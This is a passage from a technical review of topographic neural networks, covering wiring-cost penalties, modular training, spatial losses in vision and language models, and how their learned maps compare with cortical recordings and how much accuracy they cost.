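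| Connection | Size of weight | Cost before the swap | Cost after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left input to P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Right input to P | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| P to right output | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Left input to Q | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Q to left output | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5.6 | 22.1 | 5.9 |

Swapping P and Q, along with their weights, reduces the connection-length penalty from 22.1 to 5.9. One connection gets longer, but it is weak. The network still computes the same function, and the absolute weights still add up to 5.6, so a plain sparsity penalty is the same for both layouts.

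### Short connections and the placement of outputs

In 1992, Jacobs and Jordan proposed a bias towards short connections to explain how a brain might become modular as it develops. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, they report that networks trained with this bias tended to split tasks into subtasks. Each unit also came to receive input from a small area and send output to a small area, as in a topographic map.

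One of their simulations used the what-and-where task, in which a network must report both the identity and the location of an object. The identity and location outputs were in different places, and separate groups of hidden units formed for the two tasks. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, object that this placement largely decided the result. When the two sets of outputs are far apart, a hidden unit that serves both needs at least one long connection, so the penalty on connection length favours separate groups. Later simulations of evolving neural development support the objection, since they produced modules only after their designers both limited the reach of connections and moved the two sets of outputs far enough apart.

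Di Ferdinando and colleagues also showed that modules can form without a wiring cost. They used a genetic algorithm to choose which outputs each of 18 hidden units connected to, and trained the weights by backpropagation. On average, the evolved networks used 12.2 hidden units for identity alone, 4.7 for location alone and 1.1 for both, and they had almost no error. The units had no positions, so the modules had no topographic arrangement.

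### Brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, combined a wiring cost with swaps like the one above. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), spaces the units of each layer evenly along a line and stacks the layers a fixed distance y apart. A connection with weight w costs |w| times its length, which is its horizontal span plus y. The y|w| term is an ordinary sparsity penalty, and the span term penalizes strong connections more the further they reach sideways. If the lines have zero length, only the sparsity penalty remains.

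The third part of the method periodically swaps units. Every 200 training steps, it ranks the units of a layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. For each of the top units (6 in the smallest experiments, 30 in most others), it finds the swap within the layer that would give the lowest wiring cost, and makes it if that lowers the current cost. This takes much less computation than trying every order of the units.

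Swaps are needed because gradient descent changes weights gradually, and the stages between two good layouts can be worse than either. In the three-row network, suppose a hidden unit on the left carries a signal from the right-hand input to the right-hand output through two weights of 1. A spare hidden unit on the right has weights of 0. Both units are linear, so the strength of the signal through a unit is the product of its two weights. The length penalty is 4 + 4 = 8 with the left unit carrying the signal, and would be 1 + 1 = 2 with the right unit carrying it instead.

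If the spare unit takes over a share s of the signal while the total strength stays the same, the cheapest possible cost is

2√s + 8√(1 − s).

The penalty rises from 8 to about 8.25 at s = 1/17 before it falls to 2. The task loss doesn't help start the transfer either, because a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero has zero gradient. Gradient descent therefore keeps the detour, whereas a swap lowers the penalty from 8 to 2 in one step.

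Liu and colleagues compared the parts of the method on a small regression problem. The sparsity penalty alone gave a sparse network without modules. Adding either the distance term or the swaps made the network easier to read, and the network trained with both was the easiest to read, with two parallel modules. But when they removed the smallest weights to see how few the network needed, the version without swaps did about as well as the full method. On this problem, at least, the swaps mainly improved the layout.

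The method revealed recognizable structure in several other small tasks:

| Task | Structure after training | Ordinary training | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formulas with no shared inputs | Two separate modules | Loss 0.0058 | Loss 0.0074 |
| x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃² | Three active units in one layer, one per square | Loss 0.000011 | Loss 0.000085 |
| √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²) | One unit that tracks the sum under the root | Loss 0.00012 | Loss 0.0013 |
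| Addition modulo 59 | Three parallel modules | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Combining permutations of four objects | Nine active embedding units | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Handwritten digits | Sparse network, with outputs 1 and 7 adjacent | 98.5% correct | 98.0% correct |

Liu and colleagues describe the loss of performance as modest, which is fair for the classification tasks. But the error on the third formula grew about elevenfold, though it remained small.

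The visible structure can be hard to interpret. In the network for modular addition, removing one of the three modules reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to a majority vote that corrects errors. If the modules were redundant, removing one should reduce accuracy much less, so it seems more likely that each module supplies evidence that the other two lack.

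The permutation task has a similar problem. The network has nine active units, the same number as the entries in a 3 × 3 matrix representation of the permutations, and one unit cleanly separates even permutations from odd ones. But when Liu and colleagues fitted the learned embedding as a linear transformation of that representation, the best fit left 56% of the embedding's squared size unexplained. The matching count was therefore weak evidence that the network had learned the matrix representation.

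The layout also varied between runs. In the modular addition task, random changes to the initial weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ led to quite different connections in the later part of the network, although the modules stayed in mostly the same positions. Different random seeds gave more varied arrangements, so a module found in one network may be in a different place in another.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a two-layer transformer that had to infer the slope of a line from one example. Several units were correlated with the slope, but none determined it alone. The networks for all of these tasks are small enough to draw on a page, and they leave open whether the method would work on large language models.

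### Recurrent networks on a sheet

In a recurrent network, which feeds a layer's activations back into the same layer at the next time step, the penalty on connection length also applies between units on the same sheet. Placing units that exchange signals close together therefore directly reduces the penalty.

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) arranged 400 hidden units on a 20 × 20 grid and trained the network on 20 simple cognitive tasks based on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share subtasks, so groups of units that specialize in a subtask can serve several tasks. They applied a sparsity penalty to all weights and an additional penalty proportional to connection length to the recurrent weights.

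After training, only about 100 units varied appreciably with the tasks, most of them near the middle of the grid. Liu and colleagues grouped these units by how much their activity varied in each task, without using their positions. They counted isolated units, those with none of their eight neighbours in the same group, and measured how far each group spread over the grid. For comparison, they shuffled the grouped units among their positions 10,000 times. The network trained with BIMT had clearly fewer isolated units and more compact groups than the shuffled versions. Networks trained with only the sparsity penalty, or with no penalty, fell within the range of the shuffled versions.

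A network can solve the 20 tasks using only connections from each unit to itself, so they are a weak test of communication between units. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 84 harder tasks that require units to interact, this time with the hidden units on a line, and again found spatial groups. BIMT balanced accuracy and sparsity better than the plain sparsity penalty on the 20 tasks, where the hidden units were on a grid, but only about as well on the 84 tasks.

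Some long connections remained despite the penalty. Weights fell quickly with distance but had a second, smaller peak at about 0.6 of the grid's side length, probably from links between groups. A penalty has an advantage over a strict limit on length here, because the network can keep a long connection that helps the task enough.

Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks, also from 2023, use a similar constraint. As they learned to solve an inference task, they developed modules with a few shortcuts between them, and units with similar functions ended up near each other. The units had mixed selectivity, meaning each responded to a combination of variables.

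Later versions use the shape of a real brain instead of an artificial grid. In *Cortically Embedded RNNs* (2025), each unit sits at the centre of an area of the macaque or human cortex, and the penalty depends on distance along the folded surface. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that training such a network first established the spatial structure, then partly reversed it as the network learned its task. The strength of the final structure may therefore depend on the length of training.

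### The interactive topographic network

The interactive topographic network (ITN) is a vision model that combines a wiring cost with limits on the signs of connections. It adds three layers, each with 32 × 32 positions, to a trained convolutional network, ResNet-50. Every position has an excitatory unit, whose outgoing weights are all positive, and an inhibitory unit, whose outgoing weights are all negative. Both types of unit can send signals within a layer, but only excitatory units send signals to the next layer. The wiring cost grows with the square of a connection's length.

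The model was trained to recognize 100 faces, 100 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene. Patches for the three domains formed in all three layers, at roughly matching positions, since this alignment keeps the connections between layers short. The correlation between two units' responses also fell smoothly with the distance between them, although no term in the objective required this.

Local wiring alone was not enough to produce this organization, as the designers found when they removed constraints:

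| Version of the model | Patches for faces, objects and scenes | Correlation falls with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Yes | Yes |
| Excitatory and inhibitory units, but both send signals forward | Weaker | Yes |
| Only positive forward weights, no separate unit types | Yes | Yes |
| Only positive forward weights, no learned connections within layers | Yes | Yes |
| Wiring cost and connections within layers, no sign limits | No | Very weakly |

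The model needed at least one of the two sign constraints, but either was enough. The version with neither also had the highest wiring cost at the same penalty strength.

When wiring is short, nearby units share many inputs, but whether they become alike also depends on the signs of their weights. Consider two neighbouring units that receive the same two inputs, which vary independently and by equal amounts. If their weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), their summed inputs have a correlation of −1. The wiring cost doesn't penalize this because it depends on the size of the weights and not on their signs. Positive weights rule out negative correlations here, and weights of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) give a correlation of 0.8. Positive weights therefore tend to make nearby units alike. The model also normalizes each layer's activations, which makes units compete and keeps them from all becoming alike.

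The recurrent network trained on 20 cognitive tasks formed spatial groups without sign limits, so these limits are not necessary in every network. That network differed from the ITN in its tasks, its strong sparsity and its use of swaps, and it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The ITN's designers expected that local wiring alone might be enough for tasks that demand more of the connections within a layer.

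They also deleted patches of the ITN's last layer and found that its topographic domains were only partly separate modules. Removing 20% of the units around the peak of selectivity for one domain harmed recognition in that domain most, but also significantly harmed recognition in the other two. The same happened when they deleted the most selective units regardless of position, so irregular patch boundaries did not fully explain the damage to the other domains.

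Increasing the penalty kept reducing the weighted wiring cost, with little effect on accuracy. The average squared length of the strongest 1% of connections fell at first but rose again once the penalty was very strong. Beyond a certain point, training can reduce the weighted cost by shrinking weights, without making the strongest connections any shorter.

The wiring cost applied only to the added layers. For a full map of the visual field, it would favour different connections at different places, which convolutional layers do not allow because they use the same filters everywhere.

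### Blending neighbouring filters

An architecture can also build in local interactions instead of learning them under a penalty. In *Local lateral connectivity is sufficient for replicating cortex-like topographical organization*, Qian, Dehghani and colleagues (2024) arranged the channels of each convolutional layer in ResNet-18 on a sheet and replaced each channel's activation with an average over its neighbours. They tried equal weights, weights that fall off smoothly with distance, and a "Mexican hat" profile, which adds the nearest neighbours and subtracts those slightly further away. At the edges of the sheet, the average includes activations from the previous layer. The averaging area shrank during training. They trained the network only to classify photographs.

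In Qian and colleagues' network, smooth maps formed for the orientation, fineness and colour of patterns, and deeper layers developed patches for categories such as faces and scenes. They conclude that local connections within a layer may be enough to produce topography without a spatial loss or a special learning rule.

However, blending makes neighbours alike almost by definition. If each activation is the average of a 3 × 3 square of independent channels, two adjacent averages share six of their nine channels and have a correlation of 2/3 before any learning. Smoothness after blending is therefore weak evidence of learned order, and the arrangement of the categories is more informative. Blending also affects learning, because each channel's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients at nearby positions. With plain averaging, neighbouring filters therefore receive similar updates, as neighbouring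 prototypes do under Kohonen's rule. The shrinking blending area also resembles Kohonen's shrinking neighbourhood.

The version with smoothly falling weights classified 53% of test images correctly, compared with 69.57% for ordinary ResNet-18 and 43.9% for TDANN. It also had shorter wiring than TDANN, although training did not penalize wire length.

### Topoformer

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) applies local connections to the attention layers of a transformer. It places the entries of each query, key and value vector on a square grid. Before the dot product of query and key, spatial querying replaces each query entry with the sum of the entries in a small circle around it. The score qkᵀ becomes qMkᵀ, where each column of M contains ones for the entries in one circle and zeros elsewhere.

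With three entries, M could produce the sums q₁ + q₂, q₂ + q₃ and q₁ + q₃. For the query (1, 2, −1) and the key (1, 0, 2), the ordinary score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −1. The three sums are 3, 1 and 0, so the new score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 3. If two neighbouring query entries have opposite values, they cancel in any sum that includes both. Signals therefore pass through most strongly when neighbouring entries vary together, which encourages this organization during training.

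This is a preference, not necessarily a strict limit. The matrix M in the example is invertible, so the weights that compute the query could in principle undo the summing and give any score that ordinary attention can. But training would have to find those weights, and smooth patterns are presumably easier to learn.

Spatial querying organizes only the queries and keys. To organize the values and the output of the attention layer, Binhuraib and colleagues added spatial reweighting, which replaces the fully connected output matrix with one where each output entry receives input only from nearby value entries. They found that a clear map developed only if these weights started out large and positive. This agrees with the ITN experiments, where short connections produced similar neighbours more reliably if the signals between layers were excitatory.

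The design uses a single attention head, because the order of several heads would be arbitrary. With one head, the whole layer can form a single map, but the model cannot compute several attention patterns in parallel.

Binhuraib and colleagues first trained one-layer models with 400 entries on a 20 × 20 grid to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The ordinary model was 83% accurate, the version with spatial querying 81%, and the version with both spatial querying and spatial reweighting 75%. Larger circles for spatial querying reduced accuracy and weakened the maps, probably because summing over a wide area discards too much information. The size of the circles for spatial reweighting had no measurable effect on accuracy.

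They then trained a 16-layer version of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. The average score on GLUE, a set of language tests, was 78.1 with several heads, 76.9 with one head, and 75.3 with one head and both spatial changes. Using a single head accounted for nearly half of the total drop. In this larger model, the queries and keys had the clearest order and the values the weakest.

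### Short wiring without similar neighbours

Constraining wiring and rewarding similarity between neighbouring units can lead to different networks. *Wiring Minimization of Deep Neural Networks* examined when minimizing wire length produces maps of the visual field. Networks with only connections between layers typically developed a single map, and sometimes none. Several maps appeared only when units within each layer had enough connections to one another. Short wiring between layers gives a unit inputs from a small area, but its neighbour can use the same inputs quite differently.

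Neighbouring units with similar responses can also have long wires. In the three-row network, suppose both hidden units sit side by side on the left and copy the right-hand input. Their responses are identical, so moving the pair to the right would not lower a loss that rewards similarity between neighbours, but it would shorten each incoming connection from 4 to 1. Similar neighbours can also have long wires in TopoLM, because the positions in its layers are shuffled.

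When neighbouring units are similar, someone inspecting a network can more easily guess what a unit responds to from the units around it. Short wiring makes it easier to trace where a unit's signals come from and go to, but the units along the way may have unrelated functions. A smooth map is therefore not enough to show that a computation is local. Researchers also need to measure the length of the connections that matter to the output, and the size of a connection's weight is only a rough guide to whether it matters.

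## How closely the learned maps match the cortex

Neuroscientists designed many topographic networks as models of the brain and have compared the learned maps with recordings from monkeys and people. A resemblance supports the spatial constraint only if a similar network without the constraint does not show the same resemblance, and several published resemblances fail this test.

### Orientation maps and category patches

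Margalit, Lee and colleagues made the most detailed comparison for vision in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*. They compared an early layer of TDANN, the network trained with a relative spatial loss, to macaque primary visual cortex, and a late layer to the higher visual cortex of eight people. The controls included the same network trained without the spatial loss and a self-organizing map fitted to AlexNet's activations. Ranges in the table show the spread over training runs or a 95% confidence interval.

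| Measure | Cortex | TDANN | No spatial loss | Self-organizing map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of orientation map | 0.68 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Smoothness of map for fineness of stripes | 0.53 | 0.38–0.54 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Pinwheels per squared column spacing | about 3.1 | 2.0–2.3 | 0.2–0.8 | 0 |
| Units sharply tuned to orientation | 45% | 20–31% | 35–50% | none |
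| Agreement with human category patterns | 0.72–0.75 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.31–0.35 |

Column spacing is the distance over which the orientation pattern repeats. The last row measures whether the same categories evoke similar patterns of selectivity, and its cortex value comes from comparing people with one another.

TDANN is closest to the cortex on most rows, but the spatial loss moves the share of sharply tuned units away from the macaque value. The spatial loss also adds little to the agreement on category patterns, which comes mostly from learning to tell photographs apart.

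TDANN's category patches did not differ significantly from human ones in number or size. The interactive topographic network, which is trained with a penalty on long connections, had more than twice as many patches as the human maps, and the self-organizing map's patches were larger than human ones. TDANN had patches for objects, which the human maps lack, and a large central patch for places with face patches on either side. The overlap of face and place selectivity, on a scale where 0.5 means no relation, was 0.14–0.26 in TDANN and 0.40–0.45 in people, so the model separates the two more strongly than people do.

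Margalit and colleagues used the same benchmarks to choose the weight of the spatial loss, so these matches are not fully independent predictions. However, a single weight, 0.25, gave the best match for pinwheels, patches and category patterns together. That would be surprising if the model were wrong in every respect.

*Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to area MT, where cells respond to the direction of motion. The trained layer developed patches of similar direction with pinwheels between them. The comparison value for macaques is about 4.9 pinwheels per square millimetre. The analysis first smooths the units' responses to imitate optical imaging, and smoothing alone can create pinwheels. If each unit's preferred direction is represented by a random arrow, averaging neighbouring arrows gives a smooth field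 with a pinwheel wherever the average is zero. The natural baseline for the model's pinwheel density is therefore the density in a smoothed random map.

TDANN failed a test on categories related to action. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) scanned 18 people as they viewed faces, bodies, hands, tools, other graspable objects and objects too large to grasp. On the underside of the left visual cortex, regions for body parts and for objects did not overlap. On its outer side, the hand and tool regions shared 45% of the smaller region's voxels, and among objects, the response was weakest to those too large to grasp, stronger to graspable ones and strongest to tools.

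Five TDANNs reproduced the division between body parts and objects, but not the link between hands and tools. The overlap score was 0.59 both for hands with tools and for hands with other graspable objects. TDANN's designers did not set out to model the outer side of the cortex, so this result limits the model's scope more than it refutes the model. Two networks without topography, one of them trained to recognize actions in videos, also showed no organization by action. The problem is therefore probably in the features, since a spatial loss can only arrange what a network has learned to represent.

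A model of the cortex should also predict the effects of stimulating it. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, researchers used responses to 4,000 images to align a simulated electrode grid on TDANN's sheet with electrodes implanted in two macaques. They then predicted how stimulating each site would shift the animal's choice between two pictures. Predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.53, although the model tended to overestimate the effect. The simulation needs a sheet because the current's effect weakens with distance from the electrode. Repeating the predictions with the units' positions shuffled would show how much of the success depends on the learned map.

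### Where people recognize objects

All-TNN, in which each image location has its own weights, developed smooth orientation maps with pinwheels in its first layer and clusters for faces, places and tools in its last layer. Without the spatial loss, both layers had salt-and-pepper maps.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the network shares people's spatial biases. Thirty people saw objects from 16 categories for 40 milliseconds each, at one of 25 positions on a grid, and chose the category. Lu and colleagues mapped people's accuracy across positions for each category and correlated each map with the corresponding map from each network. A second score compares how the accuracy maps differ between categories, so a general advantage for the centre of the image cannot raise it.

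| Network | Match to accuracy maps | Match to differences between categories |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.096 | 0.020 |
| All-TNN architecture, no spatial loss | 0.235 | 0.081 |
| All-TNN, α = 10 | 0.306 | 0.185 |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| All-TNN, α = 10, trained without labels | 0.271 | −0.014 |
| TDANN, trained without labels | −0.077 | 0.112 |
| Estimated ceiling from human data | 0.869 | 0.667 |

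All-TNN with α = 10 does about three times as well as the convolutional network on the first score. Two thirds of that improvement comes from giving each location its own weights. The spatial loss accounts for the rest, and for nearly two thirds of the improvement on the second score. All the networks score far below the ceiling.

The version trained without labels had largely similar maps to the one trained with labels, but it did not match the differences between categories in human behaviour. A brain-like map is therefore not enough to produce those differences.

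### Verb and noun clusters in TopoLM

For language, Rathi and colleagues compared TopoLM with brain scans of 22 people judging the similarity of spoken verbs or nouns. They gave the model the same words, calculated how strongly each unit preferred verbs to nouns, and measured the clustering of these preferences with Moran's I. They repeated the analysis after smoothing the activations, because each point in a brain scan pools the activity of many cells.

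| Map of verb and noun preferences | Per unit | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Control without a spatial loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Independent random values (calculated) | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Human brain scans | – | 0.96 |

The third row shows how much clustering smoothing alone produces in random values. The filter is a Gaussian whose width at half its height is two units. Smoothing independent random values with it gives two positions at distance d a correlation of 2^(−d²/2), because their averages share many of the same values. This correlation is 0.71 for units side by side and 0.50 for diagonal neighbours. Moran's I is calculated over four neighbours of each kind, so its expected value is about 0.60, the same as the control's score. The control's smoothed map is therefore no more clustered than smoothed noise.

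The per-unit scores are a better test of the effect of training, and on these scores the gap between TopoLM and the control is large. The human value of 0.96 is not a fair target for either column because it comes from a group average over 22 people, on a surface mesh where each point has six neighbours. Both the averaging and the scanner's coarse sampling affect the score.

The control's 0.11 is harder to explain. If its units are in arbitrary order, Moran's I should average −0.001 on a 28 × 28 sheet, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The control's value is about six standard deviations above that average, and it was almost the same on a second set of words, so chance is an unlikely cause. Rathi and colleagues don't explain it in the paper or its appendix. Some step in the analysis may make neighbouring units slightly alike, in which case TopoLM's 0.48 could also be a little too high,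 but this effect would be far too small to account for the difference between the models.

The second set of words tested a more specific prediction, based on an earlier brain-imaging study that found different responses to verbs and nouns for concrete words, such as "knit" and "goose", but not for abstract ones, such as "heal" and "clue". TopoLM's Moran's I was 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones, while the control scored 0.11 and 0.12. The original scans were not available, so the match covers only the direction of the effect, not its size or location.

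Moran's I needs a significance test beside it, because a map can be smooth even when few units reliably distinguish verbs from nouns. Topoformer, which uses local connections in place of a spatial loss, had unsmoothed scores of 0.66 on the first set of words, and 0.60 and 0.61 for the concrete and abstract words of the second. But only about 11% of its units distinguished verbs from nouns reliably in the first set, and none did in the second. Neighbouring units that respond similarly also share the chance differences between two lists of words, so even a meaningless contrast can give a smooth map. When Rathi and colleagues counted only groups of significant units in the first set, TopoLM scored 0.52 and Topoformer −0.51.

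Topoformer is a baseline rather than a controlled comparison because it was trained on different text and a different task, and has a single attention head. It developed clusters that respond more to sentences than to strings of invented words. Binhuraib and colleagues also report that Topoformer's main patterns of variation can be aligned with those in the human language network.

As in the brain, TopoLM has several clusters that respond more strongly to sentences than to invented words, and their response profiles are similar. Unlike the brain's language areas, these clusters respond no more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. The control model, which lacks the spatial loss, has the same discrepancy, so the spatial loss is probably not the cause.

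### Topo-Omni's combined sheet

Neuroscientists find specialized regions in people's brains with localizers, which are standard sets of contrasting stimuli. AlKhamissi and colleagues used localizers to find such regions on Topo-Omni's sheet for vision, sound and language. They then compared each region's average response to ten kinds of stimuli with brain scans of six people.

The correlations were 0.88 for the face region, 0.89 for the object region and 0.69 for the speech region. Scenes (0.63) and written words (0.61) narrowly missed significance, and bodies (0.38) fell well short. The resemblance in responses comes from the pretrained model rather than the spatial loss, since a control version fine-tuned without that loss had an average rank correlation of 0.49 with the human profiles, against 0.51 for Topo-Omni.

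The spatial loss changed the layout. For every localizer, selective units formed compact clusters in Topo-Omni but were scattered in the control. The difference was smaller for language and reasoning, perhaps because the spatial training used videos while these tests used text. For voices, the clustering was statistically indistinguishable from that in scans of 218 people, but this comparison was also made after smoothing, which can produce strong clustering by itself. Independent random values would have an ordinary Moran's I of about 0.88 after smoothing with a filter twice as wide as TopoLM's, at the same spacing between units. The difference between Topo-Omni and the control is stronger evidence because both were smoothed equally.

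Topo-Omni also developed smooth maps of position in the visual field and of the pitch of tones. Its visual maps had no clear pinwheels of the kind seen in orientation maps, and its pitch map was orderly only locally, without the overall progression from low to high found in the auditory cortex.

The clusters affect the model's output. Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision encoder reduced face identification to nearly zero and left other categories largely intact. Pushing 15% of the face-selective units towards their typical response to faces made the model report a face for almost any picture. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that researchers can run similar interventions on ordinary models if they select units by their responses. On the topographic model's sheet, the target units are close together, like the neurons that a surgeon or an electrode targets in the brain.

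They also used the model to search for unknown brain regions. They grouped short video segments by meaning, chose the groups that evoked the most selective activity on the sheet, and checked brain scans of 83 people who had watched the videos. Two groups, animals and natural landscapes, evoked distinct activity in the prefrontal cortex. However, all the animal segments came from one video and all the landscape segments from another, so the activity could reflect other differences between the videos, such as their music, pace or narration. Only tests with new videos can rule this out.

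### Four explanations of cortical maps

The models express different ideas about why the cortex has maps:

- **Smooth responses.** Learning favours similar activity in nearby cells. TDANN, TopoLM and Topo-Omni implement this directly.
- **Short wiring.** This is the wiring-economy hypothesis, in which similar neighbours are a consequence of short connections.
- **Redundancy reduction.** An efficient code avoids sending the same information twice, so cells should be as independent as possible. The dependence that remains determines which cells become neighbours.
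- **One feature space.** The cortex represents objects along a set of continuous dimensions, and the map is a smooth projection of this space onto a flat surface. Patches for faces or places are regions of the projection and need no special mechanism.

Several researchers regard smoothness as a convenient proxy for short wiring. Margalit and colleagues tested this by adding imaginary fibres between adjacent layers of TDANN until every strongly active unit had one nearby. The total fibre length needed fell as the weight of the spatial loss rose, although training never penalized length. This makes smoothness a plausible proxy for short wiring between areas. TDANN has no connections within a layer, so the test leaves out the short-range wiring that makes up much of the cortex.

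Keller and colleagues argue that topographic organization comes from redundancy reduction. Their topographic variational autoencoder, which has no wiring term, formed face clusters similar in size and density to those in their own version of TDANN. They note that both models rely on local correlation, so the redundancy and wiring explanations may be compatible. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) objects that efficient coding, which only removes redundancy, does not account for the computation the brain must do to make its input useful. That computation can involve discarding information or making hidden structure explicit.

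Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) support the feature-space explanation in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained an AlexNet, with no sheet and no labels, to tell individual photographs apart. Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words emerged in the same layers. Deleting each group harmed performance on different categories, and the patterns of damage had an average correlation of only 0.02. Selectivity can therefore arise without a map, but a further rule must still place the selective units together. Doshi and Konkle's self-organizing map of AlexNet's features is one way to do this. The feature-space explanation is compatible with any of the other three because it concerns what the map arranges, while they concern why the arrangement is smooth.

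All four predict that neighbouring cells will usually have similar preferences, that face cells will cluster, and that the cluster will lie within a larger zone for animals. More of this evidence will not help to choose between them. Other observations could:

- **Cells with opposite signs.** Suppose two cells respond to the same edge, but one is excited when the other is suppressed. Redundancy reduction, as in topographic independent component analysis, can place them side by side because they are active at the same times. A loss on ordinary correlations would push them apart.
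- **Similar cells with different targets.** If two groups of cells respond alike but send their signals to distant, separate areas, short wiring can favour splitting them up. Smoothness favours keeping them together.
- **Hands and tools.** Cortinovis and colleagues suggest that these regions may overlap because people see hands and tools together, or because using tools links them. A network that learns to control a hand could help to separate these possibilities. If hand and tool units came together only when their outputs went to the same place, wiring would be the better explanation. If they came together wherever the outputs went, the new features would be enough.
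- **Species without maps.** Any general explanation has to say why the pressure towards orientation maps is weaker or absent in mice and rats.

AlKhamissi and colleagues say that Topo-Omni does not establish the relative roles of wiring, development, input statistics and learning. The other models so far do not establish them either.

### From resemblance to a shared cause

The common argument that the brain's patches must arise for the same reason as a model's is weak, because many rules produce patches. Face clusters have appeared with correlation losses, weight losses, wiring penalties, Kohonen's rule, a topographic prior and the blending of neighbouring channels. Deb and colleagues report that TopoLoss, whose design borrows from synaptic pruning, reproduces features of both visual and language cortex. Suppose one rule has a 90% chance of producing face patches and another has an 80% chance.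 Someone who gave each rule a 50% chance of operating in the brain should raise the first to only 53% after learning that the brain has face patches.

Quantitative details distinguish the rules better. The self-organizing map's patches are too large and the interactive network has too many, which counts against those particular models. But the size and number of patches also depend on settings such as the width of the neighbourhood or the strength of the penalty. A fair comparison would tune every model equally on some brain measurements and then test it on others.

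Good prediction of brain activity is even weaker evidence for topography. The usual method fits each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the units' activations, whatever their positions, so the spatial loss can affect the score only by changing those activations. In practice, the loss has little effect on the score. TopoLM scored 0.78 on a set of language benchmarks and its control scored 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. Topo-Omni and its control were within 0.005 of each other in all twelve visual regions tested. Prince and colleagues predicted responses in face, body, scene and word regions from a network with no spatial layout, even when they restricted the fit to small numbers of selective units with positive weights.

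Margalit and colleagues found an advantage for TDANN with a stricter method that pairs each voxel with a single unit. With weighted sums, TDANN had done no better than its control, probably because a weighted sum can reproduce a voxel's response from units that individually respond nothing like it. The stricter result is good evidence that the spatial loss makes individual units' responses more brain-like, but it doesn't test how the units are arranged, because the pairing would give the same score if they were anywhere else on the sheet.

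## Effects on accuracy, dimensionality, robustness and compression

A network trained with a spatial loss usually does its task slightly worse than an ordinary network, as one would expect when the same weights have to satisfy two objectives. The drop ranges from nothing measurable to a large part of the network's accuracy. The spatial loss also affects how much the units' responses vary, how well the network tolerates noise and how far it can be compressed.

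### The cost in accuracy

TopoLM gives the best-controlled comparison for language, because Rathi and colleagues trained a second model with the same architecture, text and settings but no spatial loss.

| Test | TopoLM | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting unseen text (validation loss, lower is better) | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| Choosing the acceptable sentence of a pair (BLiMP) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
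| Language tasks after fine-tuning (GLUE) | 0.68 | 0.65 |

TopoLM's validation loss corresponds to a perplexity of 21.7, compared with 19.4 for the control. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and it gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty about the next token. On BLiMP, where guessing scores 0.5, TopoLM's margin over chance is about a fifth smaller than the control's.

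TopoLM's higher GLUE score is more surprising. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the spatial loss, which they kept during fine-tuning, reduced overfitting. Fine-tuning TopoLM without the spatial loss would test this. They trained only one model of each kind, so chance may also explain part of the gap. Topoformer, which uses local connections, scored lower on GLUE than a comparable ordinary model, although Binhuraib and colleagues do not consider the drop significant.

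For vision, Deb and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 on ImageNet with TopoLoss, which compares a layer's weights with a blurred copy. They report how far each topographic network fell below its ordinary counterpart:

| Network | Where the constraint applies | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLoss | 8 places | 3% |
| TopoLoss | 19 convolutional layers | 7% |
| TopoLoss with a weight of 50 | 19 convolutional layers | 25% |
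| TDANN | 8 places | 5% or 6% |

The 3% and 7% figures are reported without a loss weight, and both values are given for TDANN. A larger network can make up for the lost accuracy. A ResNet-50 with a TopoLoss weight of 1 was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18.

TDANN learned without labels, while the TopoLoss networks trained on the labels used in the test, which gives them an advantage. Comparing each network with its own baseline removes most of this advantage. But a spatial loss may conflict more with one training objective than with another, so the 3% and 5% drops do not show which loss is better.

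Deb and colleagues also report that TopoLoss reduced accuracy less than blending neighbouring channels did. This comparison is more direct because both kinds of network learned from ImageNet labels. The TopoLoss networks trained for 12% fewer passes through the data.

TopoLoss had little effect on BLiMP scores in language models with about 125 million parameters. GPT-Neo did about as well with it as without it, and NanoGPT came close to its baseline. NanoGPT is similar in size to TopoLM, and both trained on 10 billion tokens from the same collection of web text. However, TopoLoss constrains one weight matrix in each block, while TopoLM's loss covers the output of every attention and MLP layer. TopoLoss may therefore have lowered scores less than TopoLM's loss did because it constrains the model less, rather than because it is a better loss.

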